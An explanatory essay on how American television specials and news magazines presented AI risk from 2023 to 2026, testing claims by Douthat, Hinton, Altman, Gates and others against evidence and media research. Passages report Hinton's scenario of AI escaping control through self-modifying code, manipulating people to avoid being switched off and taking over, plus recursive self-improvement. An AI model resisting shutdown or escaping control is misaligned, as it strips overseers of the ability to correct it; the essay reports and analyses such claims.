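# AI risk on television: how specials and documentaries present it, how industry claims hold up, and what experts think

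## What counts as hype and what counts as expert assessment

Artificial intelligence (AI) became a regular subject of American television in 2023, soon after chatbots, programs that answer typed questions in fluent prose, came into wide use. News magazines, evening newscasts, documentaries and specials (one-off programmes about a single subject for a general audience) have since explained the technology, often by interviewing people who build it or used to. Their audiences are large. *60 Minutes*, the CBS news magazine, drew 7.94 million viewers for its season premiere on 13 September 2026 and 10.2 million on 4 October, with help from the football game before it, according to Poynter figures repeated in *Media Monitor* (2026).

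Ross Douthat, a new correspondent, closed that premiere with a short commentary, which Gilmour (2026) quoted at length in *Ross Douthat Delivers Dire AI Warning to Close Out 60 Minutes Debut*. Douthat told viewers that "we may have a narrow window this year, not the next 10" to make AI safe for humanity. That sentence joins two claims that need to be checked separately. The first, that AI is not yet safe for humanity, is a risk claim, a statement about how likely or how severe a harm is. The second, that the time for fixing it may run out this year, is a forecast, a statement about what will happen by some future date. Douthat had led up to both with a capability claim, a statement about what an AI system can do now, when he said that one system had "solved a math problem in 88 hours" after people had struggled with it for almost a century.

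### How to check each kind of claim

Checking a capability claim means testing the system or inspecting what it produced. Douthat's math problem concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Mathematicians had asked for roughly 90 years whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) answered that it can. The company published a written proof and a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so outsiders can verify the result.

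Douthat's sentence passes that test but leaves out a good deal, and a viewer could wrongly picture one program working alone. *Did AI Just Solve One of Mathematics' Biggest Problems?* (Awan, 2026) explains that about 10,000 copies of the system worked at the same time, and that the Lean version took another 17 hours. The proof covers fluids under a smooth outside force, which the prize rules allow, but leaves open the better-known question about fluids without one. Two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had already made progress on closely related equations with AI tools of their own, and rumours of their work helped prompt OpenAI to start.

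Capability claims go wrong more often at the next step, when someone draws a conclusion from a test. In *A Guide to Cutting Through AI Hype*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Mitchell used the bar exam as an example. A chatbot may well pass it, but practicing law is different from answering exam questions, and courts have sanctioned lawyers who filed briefs with citations that chatbots had made up. Narayanan compared AI testing at the time to a car industry in which only the manufacturers crash-test the cars.

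People can check a forecast by waiting, but only if the forecaster named a date and an outcome they could recognise. In October 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, said on *60 Minutes* that in five years "it may well be able to reason better than us" (transcript in CBS News, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton*, 2024, an updated version of the story). The date is October 2028, but "may well" fits either result. In April 2023 Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, gave a ten-year outlook on the same programme, foreseeing "some form of very capable intelligence that can do amazing things" (CBS News, *Is artificial intelligence advancing too quickly?*). It is hard to describe an outcome in 2033 that would prove him wrong. Douthat's window has a closing date, but no visible sign would show that it had closed. Forecasters who attach probabilities to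 events are easier to hold to account, though only over many forecasts, because about three in ten of the things they call 70% likely should fail to happen.

Nobody can test a claim about catastrophe by experiment, and waiting to see whether it comes true defeats the purpose. We can still examine the argument step by step and look at the range of informed opinion. On *60 Minutes*, Hinton argued roughly that AI systems might escape control by writing code that modifies themselves, and that switching them off might fail because they will have learned how to manipulate people from everything people have written. He said they might then take over, and "it's not clear we can stop them ever wanting to". Researchers can measure the abilities that the early steps rely on, writing code and persuading people, but no test of a present system can settle what future systems would want.

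A single interview gives only one view from the range of opinion. Fortune (2023) reported that the scientists who laid the foundations of AI were warning of its dangers but did not agree on what they were. A 2024 PBS segment, in a transcript from OPB, included both Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expects AI to kill everyone, and experts who call such fears hyperbole.

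Broadcasters often present a risk claim by reporting that someone made it, which makes the claim look better tested than it is. Douthat also told viewers that a researcher had quit a major AI firm with a warning about human extinction. The researcher was Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic that week. It is easy to confirm that he gave the warning, but that has no bearing on whether he is right. His statement, quoted in the headline of Kanchwala (2026), *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'*, is both a forecast and a risk claim. Because he said "could", reaching 2030 without a catastrophe would not refute it.

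### Hype

Hype is a claim that goes beyond the evidence available at the time. Warnings can be hype as well as promises, though the word usually suggests salesmanship. In April 2023, the correspondent Scott Pelley told viewers that Google's chatbot Bard "appeared to possess the sum of human knowledge", even though his own team had evidence against it. Bard had recommended five books on inflation, and none of them existed. Yudkowsky's phrase on PBS, "inevitable doom", also went beyond the evidence, because nobody in 2024 could rule out every way of avoiding a catastrophe. Hinton said only that catastrophe was possible, which takes far less evidence to support.

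The definition applies at the moment of speaking, so a true claim can still have been hype. OpenAI first described its Navier–Stokes result to reporters on a press call. *OpenAI says it solved Navier-Stokes. Nobody has seen the proof* (Stan, 2026) is dated 8 September, as is OpenAI's page with the proof. The result was correct, but while outsiders had only the call to go on, a reporter who presented it as established was claiming more than reporters could check. Five days later, Douthat had good grounds for the same claim. On this reading, evidence counts as available once someone other than the claimant can examine it. A careful forecast can also turn out wrong without ever having been hype.

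Claims that understate AI's abilities or dangers have to meet the same standard. Mitchell liked to show audiences that ChatGPT, when told to draw a room without an elephant, drew the elephant and then assured the user that there was none. In the week or so before her discussion with Narayanan, Google and OpenAI released products that seemed not to have this problem. "I have to update my talk every three days now," she said. Someone who repeats last year's limitation on air misinforms viewers about what AI can do now, just as someone who repeats a sales pitch does. Playing down a danger also takes evidence. President Trump's statement that "very negative forces" were exaggerating the threat from AI was a claim about risk, and it needs an argument just as Coxon's does.

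### Who counts as an expert

Television uses the word "expert" loosely. In its press release for the *Breaking the Deadlock* episode "AI: Who's in Control?" (2026), PBS promised a panel of experts and named a mayor, a former senator, a union president, a financier, two journalists, the head of an AI company and one professor, Max Tegmark of MIT. That may be a sensible group to debate whether a town should accept a data center, but few of them could say whether a claim about what AI can do is true.

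Researchers inside the companies know the most about the newest systems, including ones the public has not seen. They also have salaries, often shares, and employers who can object to what they say. Fortune reported that Hinton retired from Google so that he could speak more freely. Leaving removes some of these pressures but does not add to what a person knows. Coxon had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text, according to Open Magazine's *'AI could kill us all'* (2026). That experience gives first-hand knowledge of how companies build these systems and how their staff talk, but it is much weaker evidence about what a system that does not yet exist would do.

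Academic computer scientists are freer to publish unwelcome results, but they depend on what the companies let them examine. They also have reputations to protect and sometimes books to promote (Narayanan and Mitchell each opened their event with a talk based on one). Narayanan complains that AI researchers generally predict the end of occupations they barely know. He says a researcher picks a benchmark, a standard test that covers a small part of the job, sees scores rise, extrapolates, and announces that the job will be gone in three years. His example is Hinton's 2016 prediction that radiologists would soon be obsolete. Narayanan argues that people in a profession understand the limits of AI in their own work far better. He is probably right about the detail of the work, but their livelihoods are also at stake.

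Economists and sociologists study what happens between an invention and its effects. Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026), in *Method, Mind, and Morality*, point to research on earlier general-purpose technologies such as the computer, which produced large productivity gains only long after it was introduced. Anyone forecasting mass unemployment needs to know that history, which knowledge of how neural networks work does not include.

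Professional forecasters have practice estimating the probability that events will happen by a given date, and others can score their record. Undark's *Will Artificial Intelligence Kill Us All?* (2024) featured one such forecaster, the philosopher Daniel Kokotajlo, formerly of OpenAI, alongside Narayanan, and told listeners what each of them did. The summary of CBS News' *AI risks* (2026), a *Sunday Morning* report, introduced Kokotajlo, Hinton and a third guest, Alex Turner, only as "AI experts".

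### Terms that recur on air

Large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. James Manyika of Google illustrated this to Pelley by saying "peanut butter and", which Pelley completed with "jelly". Hinton accepts that description but denies that it makes the systems simple. He argues that a system has to understand a sentence to predict the next word very accurately.

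Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of humanity permanently losing control of its future. Programmes about whether AI will "kill us all" omit the second outcome, which can occur even if everyone survives.

A person's p(doom) is their estimate of the probability that AI will cause a catastrophe. Open Magazine reported that some experts inside the leading companies privately put the chance of extinction within a decade in double digits. Such a figure is a judgement rather than a measurement, and two people who give the same number may mean different events or time periods.

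Recursive self-improvement means AI helping to build more capable successors, which then do the same. WBHM's *As AI advances, doomers warn the superintelligence apocalypse is nigh*, a public-radio report, described it as a feedback loop that could leave humans behind, watching without understanding. The claim that AI now helps to build AI is a capability claim, while the claim that the loop will leave humans behind is a forecast.

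### Framing and agenda setting

A frame is a way of presenting an issue that suggests what kind of problem it is, who causes it and what should be done. Anthis and colleagues describe frames as schemas of interpretation that people use to make sense of the world and act. They analysed millions of newspaper articles and social media posts and interviewed 57 AI professionals, 30 in 2021 and 27 in 2023. The frames they found clustered around three disputes: whether engineers design AI's abilities or the abilities emerge from scale, whether an AI system is a tool or something like a mind, and whether to speed up or slow down development. Journalists, companies and campaigners compete to promote the frames they favour, which sociologists call a framing contest.

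The Navier–Stokes proof shows how much framing can change a story even when the facts stay the same. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) presented it as a scientific breakthrough accompanied by controversy. Stan wrote about missing evidence and a dispute with rival mathematicians. Douthat made it a sign of danger by putting it first in a list that went on to AI systems hacking into companies and the end of the human race.

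Agenda setting happens before framing, through the choice of subject. Communication scholars use the term to describe how the amount and prominence of coverage influence what people think about, whatever view the coverage takes. ABC and NBC both led their evening news with AI on 14 September 2026, according to *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (Bonilla, 2026), an article on NewsBusters, a conservative site that criticises the networks. Bonilla accused ABC and NBC of spreading hysteria and praised CBS for its restraint, yet he called AI the consensus top story of the evening, so the networks shared an agenda even if they framed the story differently.

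How much either process changes opinion about AI is harder to determine, and researchers have studied the coverage itself less than one might expect. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes to AI. Nearly 60% relied on surveys, and 3.2% analysed news media.

### Main broadcasts, 2023 to 2026

- 16 April 2023: *60 Minutes* visits Google and interviews Pichai; AIwire's *Sundar Pichai Interview Stokes Debate on True Capabilities of AI Chatbots* (2023) covers the argument that followed.
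- 8 October 2023: *60 Minutes* interviews Hinton.
- 2024: PBS airs its segment with Yudkowsky.
- 12 September 2024: ABC airs *AI and the Future of Us: An Oprah Winfrey Special*.
- April 2025: *60 Minutes* interviews Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind.
- November 2025: *60 Minutes* interviews Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic.
- March 2026: the documentary *The AI Doc* opens in American cinemas.
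- 9 September 2026: TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026) reports Coxon's interview with CNN's Anderson Cooper.
- By 11 September 2026: Coxon speaks to CBS, in CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill us"* (2026).
- 13 September 2026: Douthat closes the *60 Minutes* season premiere.
- 14 September 2026: ABC and NBC lead their evening news with AI.
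- 27 September 2026: CBS's *Sunday Morning* asks whether AI will really kill us all.
- 4 October 2026: *60 Minutes* turns to jobs, in CBS News' *Will AI take your job?* (2026).
- 27 October 2026: the premiere date PBS announced for "AI: Who's in Control?"

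## Who gets invited to explain AI: the Oprah Winfrey special of 2024

ABC announced *AI and the Future of Us: An Oprah Winfrey Special* on 29 August 2024, two weeks before the broadcast. Winfrey had hosted one of America's best-known talk shows for 25 years, so she could reach people who never read technology news. The network's press release, Disney Entertainment Television's *Oprah Winfrey to Host New Primetime Special* (2024), promised conversations with "key technology experts". In the trailer, quoted in Schwartz's *Oprah, Sam Altman, and MKBHD walk into a TV show about AI*, Winfrey said she had gathered "some of our country's leading experts to answer all of our questions".

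ABC wanted to demystify AI and help viewers find their way in a changing world, which was ambitious for an hour of television. ABC's *Watch 'AI and the Future of Us'* promised a "serious, entertaining and meaningful base for every viewer to understand AI".

### The guests and their time

ABC named seven guests and gave each a task. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, would explain in plain terms how AI works and discuss AI executives' responsibility. Bill Gates, the co-founder of Microsoft, would describe coming changes in science, health and education and warn about jobs. Marques Brownlee, who reviews technology on YouTube, would give demonstrations. Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin, who founded the non-profit Center for Humane Technology, would warn about "powerful and superintelligent AI". Christopher Wray, then director of the FBI, would talk about criminals and foreign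 adversaries, and the novelist Marilynne Robinson would reflect on human values.

Several guests were well suited to their tasks. But ABC billed nobody as a researcher who studies AI systems, and it had the head of a company that sells the technology explain how it works. Quartz reported that OpenAI was then in talks to raise $6.5 billion from investors, and that Microsoft, Gates's old company, had already invested $10 billion.

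The special aired from 8:00 to 9:03 p.m., and the Disney+ version, *AI and the Future of Us* (2024), runs 45 minutes without advertisements. Harris and Raskin appeared together, so there were six interviews. The rest of the time went to the host's remarks, timelines, montages and short clips of ordinary people describing how they used AI. Laughing Place, an entertainment site that reviewed the programme that night, said each interview lasted about five minutes.

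Winfrey called herself "the surrogate viewer" in an interview with ABC's *Good Morning America* (Najib and Dunn, 2024, *Oprah Winfrey discusses her experience using AI*). She had not used AI until her first conversation with Altman, who told her what it could do for her. She then asked ChatGPT for Airbnb listings for a friend and found the speed of the answer "miraculous". A host who is new to a subject does ask the questions that many viewers would, although The A.V. Club's *Regular human being Oprah is going to teach us all about AI* made fun of the idea that someone so famous could stand in for regular people. But she is also less likely to notice an exaggeration, especially from the guest who introduced her to the subject. Each guest had five minutes, which left little time for a second question.

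### What the guests claimed

Winfrey opened by saying that AI was "still beyond our control and to a great extent, our understanding". She was right about understanding, since researchers in 2024 could not fully explain how a large language model arrives at a particular answer. Her claim about control is harder to assess, and viewers may well have imagined something more dramatic than the actual problem. Companies could restrict their systems or switch them off, but they could not reliably stop the systems from making things up or users from getting round the restrictions.

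The special's clearest claim about AI's abilities, that software can imitate a person's voice, came with a demonstration. *Oprah Meets AI*, a review by the technology writer Omar Gallaga in Book and Film Globe, describes how Brownlee asked Winfrey for a phrase and had software speak it in an imitation of his voice. Seconds later the imitation recited "Peter Piper picked a peck of pickled peppers", and Winfrey swore in astonishment. Because Winfrey chose the words on the spot, viewers had some reason to believe the recording wasn't prepared in advance. But they could not tell how often the software fails or how much of someone's speech it needs. Unlike most people, Brownlee has published years of recordings of his voice.

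Wray said that AI was most useful for "taking what I call JV criminals and making them varsity", a reference to the second and first teams in American school sports. This is also a claim about what AI can already do, and the FBI's case files would be a good place to look for evidence, but viewers cannot see them. He also predicted that elite criminals would find an AI good enough to improve their own abilities. That was "not here yet, but it's coming faster than we would like", he said, according to MediaPost's *Key Takeaways From Oprah Winfrey's AI Special*, which drew on a preview supplied by ABC. He gave no date, but he made clear to viewers which claim was about the present and which was a prediction.

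Bill Gates told Winfrey that AI in a medical appointment is "like a third person", "doing a transcript, suggesting a prescription". Doctors could already buy transcription software in 2024, but suggesting a prescription is a medical judgement, and the ability to take notes is little evidence that software can do that safely. Gates also said AI would become the most important technology of his lifetime, ahead of the personal computer, the phone and the internet, but he gave no date and no measure of importance.

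Cape Argus' *AI risks and realities* (2024) objected that Gates had left out bias, citing studies that found speech recognition misinterprets Black speakers at twice the rate of white speakers. The figure probably comes from Koenecke and colleagues, who tested systems from five large companies and published their results in 2020. The finding is a good reason to test any product that writes medical notes, but it was four years old when the special aired and could not show how 2024 products performed.

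When Winfrey asked whether AI was developing too quickly, Altman replied that it would be moving too fast if, hypothetically, a system were better at AI research than all of OpenAI and would improve itself rapidly at the push of a button. He was describing recursive self-improvement, a danger that many researchers take seriously, but his reply did not address the pace of development in 2024. Laughing Place complained that Altman and Gates both gave "vague non-answers" when Winfrey asked about their fears.

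Altman was more definite about safety testing. He wanted the government to work out how to test AI systems "like we do for aircraft or new medicines", and said that "this is now happening". He was right that it had begun. On the day ABC announced the special, the US AI Safety Institute, a government body, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their new models. But these agreements were much weaker than the rules for aircraft and medicines. A manufacturer cannot sell an airliner or a new drug until a regulator approves it, whereas the two companies had agreed to the tests voluntarily and could release a model without anyone's permission. Quartz pointed to a different tension, OpenAI's decision in May to disband its Superalignment team, which worked on the existential dangers of AI. OpenAI said other groups would absorb the work.

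Harris and Raskin supplied most of the risk claims. Their organisation later described the appearance as an introduction to the "AI Dilemma", their name for the argument that companies are racing to release AI faster than anyone can make it safe. Laughing Place found the pair truly frightened but could not see how they hoped to get the regulation they wanted. Robinson, who came last, said that "we're not enough in love with our own existence", a judgement about values that testing AI could not confirm or refute.

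Winfrey finished by calling for alertness about "what's real and what's not" and telling viewers that the stakes "could not be higher". Taken literally, the last claim is the most extreme statement of risk in the hour. But she didn't name a particular event, so a viewer could apply it to fraud, unemployment or extinction.

### Altman's account of how the models learn

Altman said that OpenAI shows its system "a thousand words in a sequence" and asks it to predict what comes next, and that in learning to predict, "it learns the underlying concepts". His description of prediction is a fair summary of pretraining, but it leaves out the later stages, in which companies use human ratings and other signals to make a model helpful and teach it what to refuse. Those stages account for much of what users notice about a chatbot.

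The dispute is about whether the models learn concepts. Cape Argus reported that many experts, none of whom it named, regard models like ChatGPT as statistical machines that find patterns in data without understanding them. The best-known version of this view comes from the 2021 "stochastic parrots" paper, in which Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors argued that a language model strings words together according to how they tend to combine, with no reference to meaning. Chatbots have made mistakes that fit this description. A system that has learned what book titles look like can produce plausible ones whether or not the books exist, as Google's Bard did when it gave *60 Minutes* five titles on inflation.

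Altman's claim nevertheless had experimental support by September 2024. Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Although the training data never showed the board, the researchers could work out the position of the pieces from the model's internal activity. When they altered that activity to represent a different position, the model's predicted moves changed to match, so it was using the information. In May 2024 researchers at Anthropic reported patterns of activity inside one of the company's chatbots that corresponded to particular things and ideas. One pattern responded to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in English and other languages, and to pictures of it.

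Prediction can therefore lead a model to form what can reasonably be called a concept. These experiments do not show that a model forms all the underlying concepts, that its concepts match people's, or that it uses them reliably. The evidence would have supported Altman if he had said that models learn some concepts but still make errors no person would make. The claim that models only find statistical patterns also went beyond the evidence, because tracking the state of a game board is at least part of understanding the game. Hinton's claim on *60 Minutes* a year earlier, that a system must understand a sentence to predict its next word well, was stronger than Altman's and needed more support.

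### What the critics predicted

The special drew criticism as soon as ABC announced it. Two days later, in *How Oprah will screw up the AI story*, Anil Dash (2024) listed the failings he expected, and wrote that he had neither seen the programme nor spoken to anyone who had. Most of these predictions are specific enough to compare with what viewers and reviewers reported.

| What Dash predicted | What happened |
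|---|---|
| "AI" would mean recent commercial products, with little about the decades of work before them | Partly wrong. Gallaga describes timelines and history montages, though the breakthrough he mentions dates only from 2017 |
| Government efforts would appear only as an arms race with China | Partly right. Altman said he talked to officials about how the US could lead, but also about working with other governments |
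| The dangers would be lost creative jobs and contrived future scenarios | Wrong. Wray discussed present crime, and Brownlee cloned a voice |
| Altman and OpenAI would define artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at almost everything) | Unclear. Altman had first say, but Harris and Raskin, who do not sell AI, spoke about superintelligence |
| Nobody would speak for labour | Right about the guests ABC announced |
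| Nobody would mention consent, or companies taking data without permission | Probably right. Gallaga, Quartz and Laughing Place report nothing about either |
| Winfrey and her guests would call errors "hallucinations" and not defects | Unclear. The same three report no discussion of errors |
| Nobody would discuss AI in military targeting or policing | Probably right. ABC billed Wray to discuss criminals and adversaries, not the government's own use |
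| The programme would be a commercial with a feel-good ending | Mostly wrong. Winfrey told Altman he might be the most dangerous man in the world, and ended with a warning |

Dash predicted the programme's omissions better than its tone. The "probably" entries are based on reviewers not mentioning a topic, and a short review can easily leave out a sentence or two from an hour of television. But if consent or military targeting had been a major theme, at least one reviewer would probably have mentioned it.

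Other critics objected to individual guests. Ed Zitron, who works in public relations and writes a newsletter critical of AI, said that Brownlee should be "absolutely ashamed of himself" for taking part. John Gruber (2024), who writes the technology blog Daring Fireball, called this remark absurd, quoting it from a report by Benj Edwards. Gruber argued that Brownlee had been invited to show AI products in prime time and could hardly turn that down just because the programme might have too few critics. Guests do not usually know who else will appear. Gruber also pointed out that the people complaining were judging a guest list, which included "obvious critics and skeptics".

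Gruber was right that nobody could review a programme from its guest list. His point about sceptics is weaker, because a sceptic can be someone who worries about AI's harms or someone who doubts its abilities. Harris, Raskin, Wray and Robinson all worried about what AI might do to people, but ABC gave none of them the task of questioning how capable it was. Altman and Gates described a very powerful technology that would do a great deal of good, while Harris and Raskin described one that might do terrible harm. A researcher such as Arvind Narayanan, who doubts many claims about AI's power and also worries about its present harms, would have disagreed with both sides about something. Edwards noted that existential risk "has its own critics", but none of them appear on ABC's list.

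### What the programme did well

The special brought useful warnings to people who might not have looked for them. ABC aired it for an hour in prime time, and Hulu and Disney+ streamed it afterwards. *Nightline*, ABC's late-night news programme, also covered Winfrey on AI that week. The programme averaged 930,000 viewers that week, according to Disney Entertainment Television (2024), though a presidential debate in the same week must account for some of them.

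Fraud was a good choice of subject because it gave viewers something practical to do, which few of the guests' larger claims did. After hearing software imitate a voice within seconds, a family has a reason to hang up and call back when a relative phones to ask for money. In an interview before the broadcast, reported by Quartz, Winfrey said people would need to develop "a suspicion muscle", and then admitted that this was "no way to live".

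Winfrey also pressed for action before the damage was done, comparing AI with cars, which did a great deal of harm before people decided they needed seat belts and speed limits. She had little faith that lawmakers would move in time. Altman's call for government testing sounded better than the arrangements he described, but a large audience learned from it that such testing was possible and had hardly begun. Gallaga wrote that some critics had expected Winfrey to gloss over AI's dangers, but he thought she asked Altman tough questions and, "somewhat miraculously", made a huge subject clear to people outside technology.

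Harris and Raskin returned in 2026 for a conversation with Winfrey before a studio audience, which also asked questions. Center for Humane Technology's *Our AI Town Hall with Oprah Winfrey* (2026) calls this conversation much deeper than the 2024 special, as one might expect given that the two had only five minutes in the special.

### Who speaks in AI news

Winfrey's guest list looks less unusual when compared with other news coverage of AI. Much of the research on that coverage is content analysis, in which researchers classify a sample of news items by fixed criteria, such as who is quoted or whether the tone is positive. In an early and much-cited example from 2018, J. Scott Brennen and colleagues examined eight months of reporting in six British outlets. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources* reports that nearly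 60% of the articles were about companies' products, announcements and initiatives. A third of journalists' sources came from industry, almost twice as many as from universities, according to the institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype*. The institute's *An Industry-Led Debate* concluded that journalists often amplified self-interested claims about AI's value and played down what governments could do.

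Those figures predate ChatGPT and come from one country, so they are best treated as historical. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) cites later work that also found that journalists favoured industry experts over academics, and that only 6% of the experts were women. It also describes how a small number of people can shape the coverage. One journalist, Cade Metz, wrote more than 200 of the 3,098 articles in a sample covering four British and American outlets over 11 years.

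Coverage that relies on industry sources is not always enthusiastic. Vicsek et al. (2026), in *Disappointment or hype*, coded 208 articles from *The New York Times*, *The Washington Post* and *The Wall Street Journal*, all from the year before the boom in generative AI (systems that produce text, images or sound). Most of the coverage was cautious and dealt more with everyday uses than with distant futures. The tone was more positive in articles where only developers or vendors discussed their own tools. This fits the idea that a second source makes a story less positive, but it doesn't prove it, because articles that quote only the vendor are often short pieces about a new product and might have been positive even with other sources.

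The Objective's *Should journalism have an industry-wide ethics policy for covering artificial intelligence?* reports that working reporters, when presented with the finding, disagreed about whether to accept company leaders' statements as sincere. Even a sincere developer can know more about a tool's successes than its failures, so sincerity would not settle the question of tone.

Academics at the universities of Manchester and Groningen also found less cheerleading than they had expected when they studied newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil from between June 2020 and September 2023. *Less hype, more drama* reports that fascination with ChatGPT went together with tension and uncertainty, and that a theme the researchers call "open-ended technological inevitability" recurred. Winfrey's special fits that description better than it fits Dash's picture of a commercial.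 She told viewers that AI "is here" and that people would adapt, and Gallaga sensed "overwhelmed resignation" throughout the hour. A programme with a fearful tone can still help a company if it leaves viewers believing that the company's product is unstoppable.

American audiences may also hear more worry about AI than others do. *The Many Morals of AI* (2026) compared news stories across regions and found that North American outlets put more emphasis on caution. Much of the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how negative the articles were overall, and North American coverage was also more negative in articles where AI was not the main subject. Part of the pessimism about AI on American television may therefore come from how reporters tell stories in general.

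### Which risks the news covers

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) looked at which AI dangers journalists write about. They collected links to English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. After they removed press releases and news aggregators, 178,172 links remained. Paywalls and dead pages reduced these to 31,252 articles they could read in full. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to pick out articles that described an effect of AI on people or society. They had first tested it against their own choices on 300 articles, where it scored 0.82 out of 1. They then sorted the harms using a published classification of AI risks.

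Socioeconomic and environmental risks came up most often, although Indian and Israeli outlets gave them a much smaller share of coverage than the rest did. Risks from how people interact with AI, such as relying on it too much, received less attention. In the United States, right-leaning outlets wrote most about malicious actors and misuse, while left-leaning outlets wrote most about socioeconomic and environmental harm.

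The same three researchers extended the work to 27 countries in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025). Of 42,853 articles, 16,312 described at least one negative impact, and the model extracted 47,731 impacts from them, nearly three per article. Societal risks were the most common, followed by legal and rights-related risks, content safety, cognitive risks, existential risks and environmental risks.

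Environmental harm came last here but fell in the top category in the six-country study, which grouped it with jobs and inequality instead of counting it separately. Such rankings depend heavily on how researchers define the categories, and they measure how often journalists mention a danger, not how likely or serious it is.

Existential risk ranked fifth of six categories in the international sample, while Winfrey gave one of her six interviews to Harris and Raskin to discuss superintelligent AI. None of her guests was assigned to discuss law or rights, the second most common category in the news and the one that best fits Dash's complaints about consent and data. Viewers of the special therefore heard about somewhat different dangers than newspaper readers did. Neither set of dangers is a reliable guide to what matters most. The samples also end in October 2024, almost two years before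 the networks covered extinction in September 2026.

These studies also deal almost entirely with text. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* points out that *The New York Times* was the main source of data in six of the most comprehensive ones, although much of the public gets its news elsewhere. Television producers choose guests partly for how well they speak and how well known they are, so figures from newspaper studies may understate famous executives' share of airtime.

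### Scoring a programme against the evidence

Counting sources and topics does not show how much of what the guests said was true, but researchers have measured this for medical television. In *Televised medical talk shows* (*BMJ*, 2014), Korownyk and colleagues examined *The Dr. Oz Show*, which Winfrey's company Harpo co-produced, and a similar programme, *The Doctors*. They randomly selected 40 episodes of each from early 2013 and recorded every recommendation. They then randomly selected 80 recommendations per show, and experienced reviewers searched the medical literature for evidence on each one.

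For *The Dr. Oz Show*, evidence supported 46% of the recommendations and contradicted 15%, and the reviewers found no evidence either way for the other 39%. The figures for *The Doctors* were 63%, 14% and 24%. The standard was lenient, since a single case report counted as support. When the reviewers counted only evidence that was at least somewhat believable, the supported share fell to 33% for *The Dr. Oz Show* and 53% for *The Doctors*. Only 0.4% of recommendations came with a disclosure of possible conflicts of interest.

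Nobody appears to have published a comparable count for AI programmes, but much of the method would carry over. Researchers could draw a random sample of broadcasts, list every claim, and have several people independently compare each one with the evidence available on the day it aired. That date matters more than it does in medicine, because a correct statement about what a chatbot cannot do may be wrong within months. Capability claims would be the easiest to score. On Winfrey's special, the evidence would support Brownlee's voice imitation and partly support Altman's remark about concepts, while the score for Gates's prescribing assistant would depend on what he meant by it.

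Forecasts and risk claims would need different measures. A scorer could check whether a forecast gave a date and a recognisable outcome, and whether a speaker describing a catastrophe gave reasons for expecting it or any idea of how likely it was. Gates's prediction about the most important technology of his lifetime and Wray's warning about elite criminals would both fail the test for forecasts.

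The closest thing to such a check on Winfrey's special is a podcast episode, re:verb's *E97* (2024), in which two specialists in rhetoric play clips from the programme and correct its claims about how language models work and how fast they are developing. They use stasis theory, a classical method that divides a dispute into questions of fact, definition, value and policy, to identify which questions the guests argued about and which they skipped. The method is good for noticing what a programme leaves out. But the hosts set out to "roast" the special and chose their clips accordingly, so we cannot use the episode to estimate what share of the special's claims would have held up.

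## How a technical claim changes on its way to air: 60 Minutes

News magazine correspondents record interviews and then write narration to join the answers together, a step that Winfrey's interviews mostly lacked. They also make claims of their own in the narration, and a technical point can change a great deal at this stage. In his *60 Minutes* report on Google, which CBS broadcast on 16 April 2023, Scott Pelley told viewers that a Google program had adapted to Bengali, the main language of Bangladesh, which it "was not trained to know". In fact Google had trained it on about 200 million tokens (words and parts of words) of Bengali.

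### The Bengali claim, step by step

The program was PaLM, a large language model that Google had announced a year earlier, though Pelley never named it. A CBS spokesperson told The Daily Beast that the passage was about PaLM, not Bard, the chatbot featured in the rest of the report. Google had since built PaLM's technology into Bard.

Sundar Pichai demonstrated PaLM's Bengali abilities at Google's developer conference in 2022, according to BuzzFeed News, and James Manyika described them to Pelley the following year. CBS wrote the narration and promoted the report on Twitter, and other outlets then wrote headlines. Noor Al-Sibai, in *Google Surprised When Experimental AI Learns Language It Was Never Trained On*, compared the system to "a human possessed". IBTimes UK ran the headline *Google's AI shocks engineers by learning new language without human assistance*, though CBS's transcript doesn't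 mention shocked engineers.

| Source | Wording | What it claims |
|---|---|---|
| Pichai on stage, 2022 | PaLM "has never seen parallel sentences between Bengali and English" | The training text contained no translations |
| Manyika on *60 Minutes* | After a little prompting, "it can now translate all of Bengali" | The system translates Bengali completely |
| Pelley's narration | The program adapted "on its own" to a language "which it was not trained to know" | Google had not trained it on Bengali |
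| *60 Minutes* on Twitter | The program "spoke in a foreign language it was never trained to know" | The same, with "never" for "not" |
| IBTimes UK's headline | It learned the language "without human assistance" | Nobody helped at all |
| Google's paper on PaLM | Bengali made up 0.026% of the training data | Google had trained it on Bengali |

The claim changed most between what Manyika said and what the narration said. On air, Manyika said nothing about what the model had read in training, but the narration came immediately before his answer, so he seemed to be confirming it. The transcript does not show whether someone at Google suggested the idea off camera or CBS's writers inferred it.

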